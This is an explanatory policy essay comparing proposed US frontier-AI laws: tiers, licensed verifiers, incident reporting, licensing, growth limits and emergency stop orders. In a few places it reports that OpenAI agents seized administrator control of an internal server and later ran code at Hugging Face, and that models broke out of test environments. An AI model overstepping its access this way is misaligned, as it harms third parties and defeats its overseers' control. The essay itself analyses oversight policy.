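Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. The 269-page draft covered topics from research funding to classroom teaching. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors split it into 11 bills because a single bill of that breadth could have gone to eight House committees.

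The draft took most of its safety definitions from the states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that, unlike the states, the draft set a revenue floor of $50 million for every frontier developer. Under that rule, a start-up that had trained a huge model but sold nothing would have had no duties.

The provisions on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties. The bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). The introduced text, *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), drops the revenue floor for basic duties and sorts developers into three tiers.

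| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A report on each new or substantially modified model at release, and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | A safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, registration, and summaries of risk from internal use |
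| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Ongoing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

Saxena describes these obligations as depending on what a system can do, but the tiers depend on operations and dollars.

The spending test is better drafted than the Carnegie paper's sample wording. It counts amounts "paid or incurred" however the company treats them in its accounts, so a firm that buys $1.5 billion of chips for AI development can't spread the cost over five years to stay below the threshold. The 36-month window moves forward every month, so a company that spends heavily for a year and then stops remains in its tier for some time, whereas under California's revenue test it could drop out the following January.

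Pellworth spends $3 billion a year, or $9 billion over three years. That makes it a large developer but leaves it $1 billion short of the top tier. An auditor would check whether Pellworth followed its own framework, as in Illinois, but no licensed verifier would have to judge whether the framework was any good. The laboratory that raises $3 billion from investors and uses its model only for its own research would owe no framework and no summaries of internal risk, because both higher tiers require revenue and it has none.

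A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise any of the thresholds but not lower them. The bill requires this official to consider advances in algorithms, but those are mostly reasons to lower the compute threshold.

### Incidents and licensed verifiers

FRONTIER's definition of a critical safety incident is wider than the states'. Theft of a frontier model's weights counts even if nobody gets hurt, and so does loss of control of a model. The developer has 72 hours to report an incident after learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that it has happened.

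That wording could have mattered at OpenAI, where staff found on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. If the research model had used more than 10^26 operations and the incident counted as loss of control, a report would have been due by about 8 July, three days before the agents ran code at Hugging Face. OpenAI could have disputed both conditions, and a report would have helped only if an official had read it promptly and understood it.

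The verifiers are private bodies that the Under Secretary licenses. They get access to staff, systems and unredacted records, report at least every six months, and examine internal use as well as released models. They judge each model by whether its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with a higher risk than a less useful one.

After each report, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the recommendations. The verifier then has a week to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The section on verification doesn't require the developer to follow the recommendations. The verifier must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

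Developers choose and pay their verifiers, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. The bill addresses this by putting a verifier's licence at risk if models it has verified turn out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But the bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, so losing their licence is the main penalty they face.

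### Why Trahan revised the bill

The July version drew its strongest criticism for overriding state law. It would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the override would take effect at once, while the market for verifiers would take years to set up. The bill's deadlines make such a gap possible. Large developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish a framework, and the largest would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one.

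In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had similarly called the original draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it harmful on balance because it would override state laws. The draft's override would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, while the FRONTIER Act's had no end date.

Trahan's revision would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal law. Politico reported that the revision also expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte had not joined the revised bill by 4 December.

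Americans for Responsible Innovation also complained that the July text left developers to decide whether to release a dangerous model. The Secretary of Commerce could intervene only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The revision appears to change little about this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill as the least prescriptive of the three main bills, with no binding federal safety standards. Giving up binding standards for flexibility is reasonable if experts can't yet agree on what the standards should be, but it leaves a great deal to the verifiers' judgement.

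### The MONITOR Act's approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act by 4 December. The bill would require developers to get a government licence before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the licensing, and independent organisations would do the verification. Hashim and colleagues think this system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The bill would leave stronger state laws in place.

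Schiff bases his case for mandatory rules on the collective-action problem that Anthropic cited when it dropped its pledge to pause. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* quotes him as seeing "too much profit motive" for voluntary commitments to hold.

Licensing also changes what happens when the regulator is slow. Suppose Pellworth finishes P-1 in March and the government still hasn't decided on it by June. Under MONITOR, P-1 stays off the market, while under FRONTIER, Pellworth has already been selling it for three months. Licensing is therefore safer if the regulator is understaffed, but it makes everyone wait longer for harmless models.

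The approach has two other weaknesses. The regulator must decide when an updated model needs a new approval, which has already given the EU trouble. Requiring approval before release also comes too late if a model has already caused harm inside the company, and it doesn't cover models that are never released, such as the research model behind most of the agents at Hugging Face.

### The SAFE AI Act and limits on growth

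Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Jacobs argues that companies now write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. She calls the proposal a floor for the states to build on.

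The draft would require government evaluators working inside the company to test a model before the developer deploys it internally and again before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would be an obvious claimant under this rule. Liability is less useful against a catastrophe that would cost more than the developer is worth.

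The proposal's most unusual power is over the pace of AI development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that Maldonado wanted to put in charge of defining frontier models, could limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow or the inputs used to develop them. It could also require a set level of meaningful human oversight, which, according to Hashim and colleagues, would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. This is company-level regulation in a strict sense, because a rate of growth describes a series of models rather than a single one.

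Such bounds would be hard to set. Suppose CAISI allowed Pellworth to at most double its training compute each year. Epoch AI's estimates imply that better algorithms alone make the same compute 1.8 to 5.3 times as effective after a year, so Pellworth's effective compute could still grow by a factor of 3.6 to 10.6. A limit on capabilities would avoid that problem but would require a stable measure of them, and ARC Prize's scores for GPT-6 Astra moved by at least 36 points when only the harness changed.

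Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, and on 4 December it was the only one with sponsors from both parties. Their main worry is delay. The Secretary's emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. By then the evaluators might be testing models two or three generations beyond those the drafters had in mind.

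None of these proposals is likely to become law in its present form. Lau and colleagues report that the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. Bills that the old Congress hasn't passed lapse when the new one meets in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Placing outsiders inside AI companies has unusually wide support. Senator Schiff, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), called truly independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law requiring every company to accept them. SAFE would send government staff into them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers independent evaluators with "employee-like access".

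A resident evaluator can see things that never appear in a report on one model. An outsider with access to OpenAI's internal alerts might have connected the warning signs that came before the July breach. An evaluator assigned only to the released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would probably have missed most of them.

But OpenAI's own staff saw those signals and let the work continue, so access alone wouldn't have been enough. The evaluator also needs to know what to report, to whom, and who can act on it. Regulatory capture is another danger when evaluators share an office with the people they assess. Rotating them between companies would help, but more people would then know several rivals' secrets.

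Government staff are easier to protect from commercial pressure than verifiers whom the developer pays. But they are harder to recruit, and a company that has quarrelled with an administration may reasonably distrust them. Such distrust seems to have shaped Anthropic's bill.

### Anthropic's framework and its leaked draft

Anthropic published a policy framework in June 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would cover developers that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. Because high spending can substitute for revenue, the investor-funded laboratory with no sales would be covered if it spent more than $1 billion in a year, although FRONTIER would leave it in the lowest tier. The start-up that spends $200 million on one model would not be covered, nor would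 an efficient laboratory with a small budget.

The company then circulated a draft bill to members of Congress, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. The bill would require covered developers to test models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Outside evaluators would review both the developers and their models. Critics focused on who those evaluators would be and how the government could stop a model.

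Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or minimum standards. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock's prediction that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or models later.

The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The judge would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider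 the harm from not stopping the model. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and Hashim adds that state legislatures and courts could not do so on grounds of catastrophic risk.

One reasonable argument for going to court first is that a power to halt a company's main product is also a power to punish a company the government dislikes. Hashim attributes the draft to a firm that "has been targeted by a capricious executive branch". Under FRONTIER, the order takes effect at once, but the developer can then demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary has to justify it. If the risk really is imminent, FRONTIER's approach is better, because a wrongly halted developer can resume work, whereas waiting for a court could allow irreversible harm.

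Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on security, containment failures and automated research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested future proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

### Amodei's outline and OpenAI's blueprint

Amodei published an outline of possible legislation on 30 November, about six weeks after the leak. The outline is closer to the SAFE draft than to Anthropic's own. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), it would require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, independent testing with government authority to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds for companies to meet before advancing further.

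He also suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Anthropic's own rule is 14 days. Under his proposal, if Pellworth finished P-1 on 1 January, its researchers could not use it on P-2 until March at the earliest. This would give evaluators time to find problems before a flawed model affected the next one. Ball and Ramakrishnan listed that risk among those that belong to the whole company.

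It is hard to decide when the waiting period should start. If every change to the weights restarted it, a company that updated P-1 weekly could never use the model for research. If only a large new training run restarted it, the company could avoid waiting by improving P-1 in small steps. Under a rule like FRONTIER's, which has officials write criteria for a "substantial modification", someone would have to decide which changes count.

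Some critics consider the outline too weak, whatever its details. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban superintelligent AI. Amodei replies that a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might develop superintelligent AI first and the benefits of AI are large.

OpenAI published a blueprint in June, before its agents broke into Hugging Face. It combines evaluations, audits, liability for severe harm, and conditions on government purchasing. The purchasing conditions would be simple to introduce, since the government already decides what it buys, but they would have little effect on a developer that can do without federal contracts or on a model that nobody sells.

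The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the gate's strength would depend on CAISI's capacity to assess every frontier release. The blueprint relies on private assessors, an industry that would have to start from scratch. The institute thinks the government might do the work faster and more independently, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess. It also thinks liability is what would give the other duties consequences, and notes that OpenAI states it only as a principle. In September, OpenAI went further and proposed safety cases before frontier training runs.

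### A charter for the company, and a voluntary accord

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act takes its main mechanism, the charter, from banking. A bank charter is permission to operate as a bank, and a regulator can attach conditions to it, supervise the holder and ultimately revoke it. A similar charter for Pellworth could cover staff vetting, the security of training methods and the use of unreleased models. The regulator would not have to wait for a release or decide whether P-1 had become a new model.

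Chartering is the most direct way to regulate the developer as an organisation. It also demands the most of the supervisor, who must understand the company well enough to write sensible conditions and be willing to enforce them. Charters can protect established firms, since a newcomer has to satisfy the regulator before it can compete. Revoking a charter is so drastic that a supervisor will need milder powers for ordinary failings.

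The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September, covers many of the same subjects but is not a law. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* places it among the administration's voluntary, industry-led safeguards, and Trump has called the commitments "morally binding".

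The main advantage of the White House approach is speed. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026, about three months after the signing, to hire external safety auditors, whereas most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months from enactment. But a company can ignore the deadline, or hire an undemanding auditor, without breaking any law. If the auditors prove capable, Congress could later make their work compulsory with less disruption.

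### The proposals side by side

The row for the charter follows the way bank charters work.

| Proposal | Trigger | Object | Occasion | Who checks | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | A model above 10^26 operations, then revenue and spending | The company, with a report on each model | Release, regular intervals and incidents | Auditors, plus licensed verifiers at the largest firms | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
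| MONITOR Act | An advanced model | The model | Before release | Independent verifiers | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | A frontier model | Each model, and the company's pace of development | Before internal use and before release | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's framework and draft | A very large model, plus AI revenue or research spending | The company and its models | New models, regular reviews and incidents | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
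| Amodei's outline | An advanced model | Each model, and its use in building the next | Before training, internal use and release | Independent evaluators inside the company | The government |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A frontier model | The model, and the developer's liability | Release, and after severe harm | Private assessors and CAISI | Refusal to buy the model |
| National AI Charter Act | Operating as an AI developer | The company | Before operating, then continuously | The chartering authority | Restricting or revoking the charter |
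| White House Accord | Signing it | The company's controls | Continuous, with auditors due by 31 December | An outside auditor and a board committee | None in law |

### Stopping a model under a company-level law

An order to stop has to identify what must stop, so even FRONTIER, the bill with the most detailed company tiers, ties its emergency orders to particular models. The Secretary must find that a developer's work on a particular frontier model, or its release or internal use of that model, presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order must name both the developer and the model or models. A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day.

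A Senate draft from September also mixes the two approaches. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators wanted a duty of care, which applies to the firm, and a power to block, which applies to the model. The combination is practical. If P-1 is dangerous and Pellworth's forty small models aren't, a regulator that could only shut down the whole company would do needless damage or, more probably, do nothing.

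So a company-level regime does need some rules about models, such as rules for altered copies. Otherwise, Pellworth could avoid an order by fine-tuning P-1 slightly. FRONTIER's orders extend to models made by modifying the weights unless the Secretary decides otherwise, and they bind affiliates and successors. The orders can also be partial. The Secretary could let Pellworth keep selling P-1 as a chatbot but forbid its use with tools, which would deal with a dangerous scaffold without stopping every use of the model.

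The emergency power need not depend on a model's training compute. Suppose Pellworth combines its forty small models into an agent that can attack power grids. Pellworth is a covered developer because of P-1, but none of the forty is a frontier model, so FRONTIER's emergency power wouldn't apply to the agent. Letting an order name any model or system that a covered developer builds or runs would close this gap. The regulator would still need evidence of danger, and the compute threshold would be used only to identify the company.

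Some orders shouldn't name a model. If the problem is a server that hundreds of agents can use to reach the internet, the order should be to disconnect the server, since a list of every model on the network would be out of date within a week. SAFE's bounds on growth and the conditions on a charter are better suited to that kind of danger.

MONITOR's model-level rules must settle much more than an emergency power's, because a licensing body has to define what counts as a new model and set a standard before anything has gone wrong. An emergency order needs only a named target and good evidence. Getting that evidence depends on the company-level duties, and FRONTIER's have a gap. Its licensed verifiers must refer imminent risks to the Secretary, but only the very largest developers have to hire one. Pellworth, with $9 billion of spending over three years, would not have to, so it could train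 P-1 and use it internally while the Secretary relied mostly on Pellworth's own summaries.
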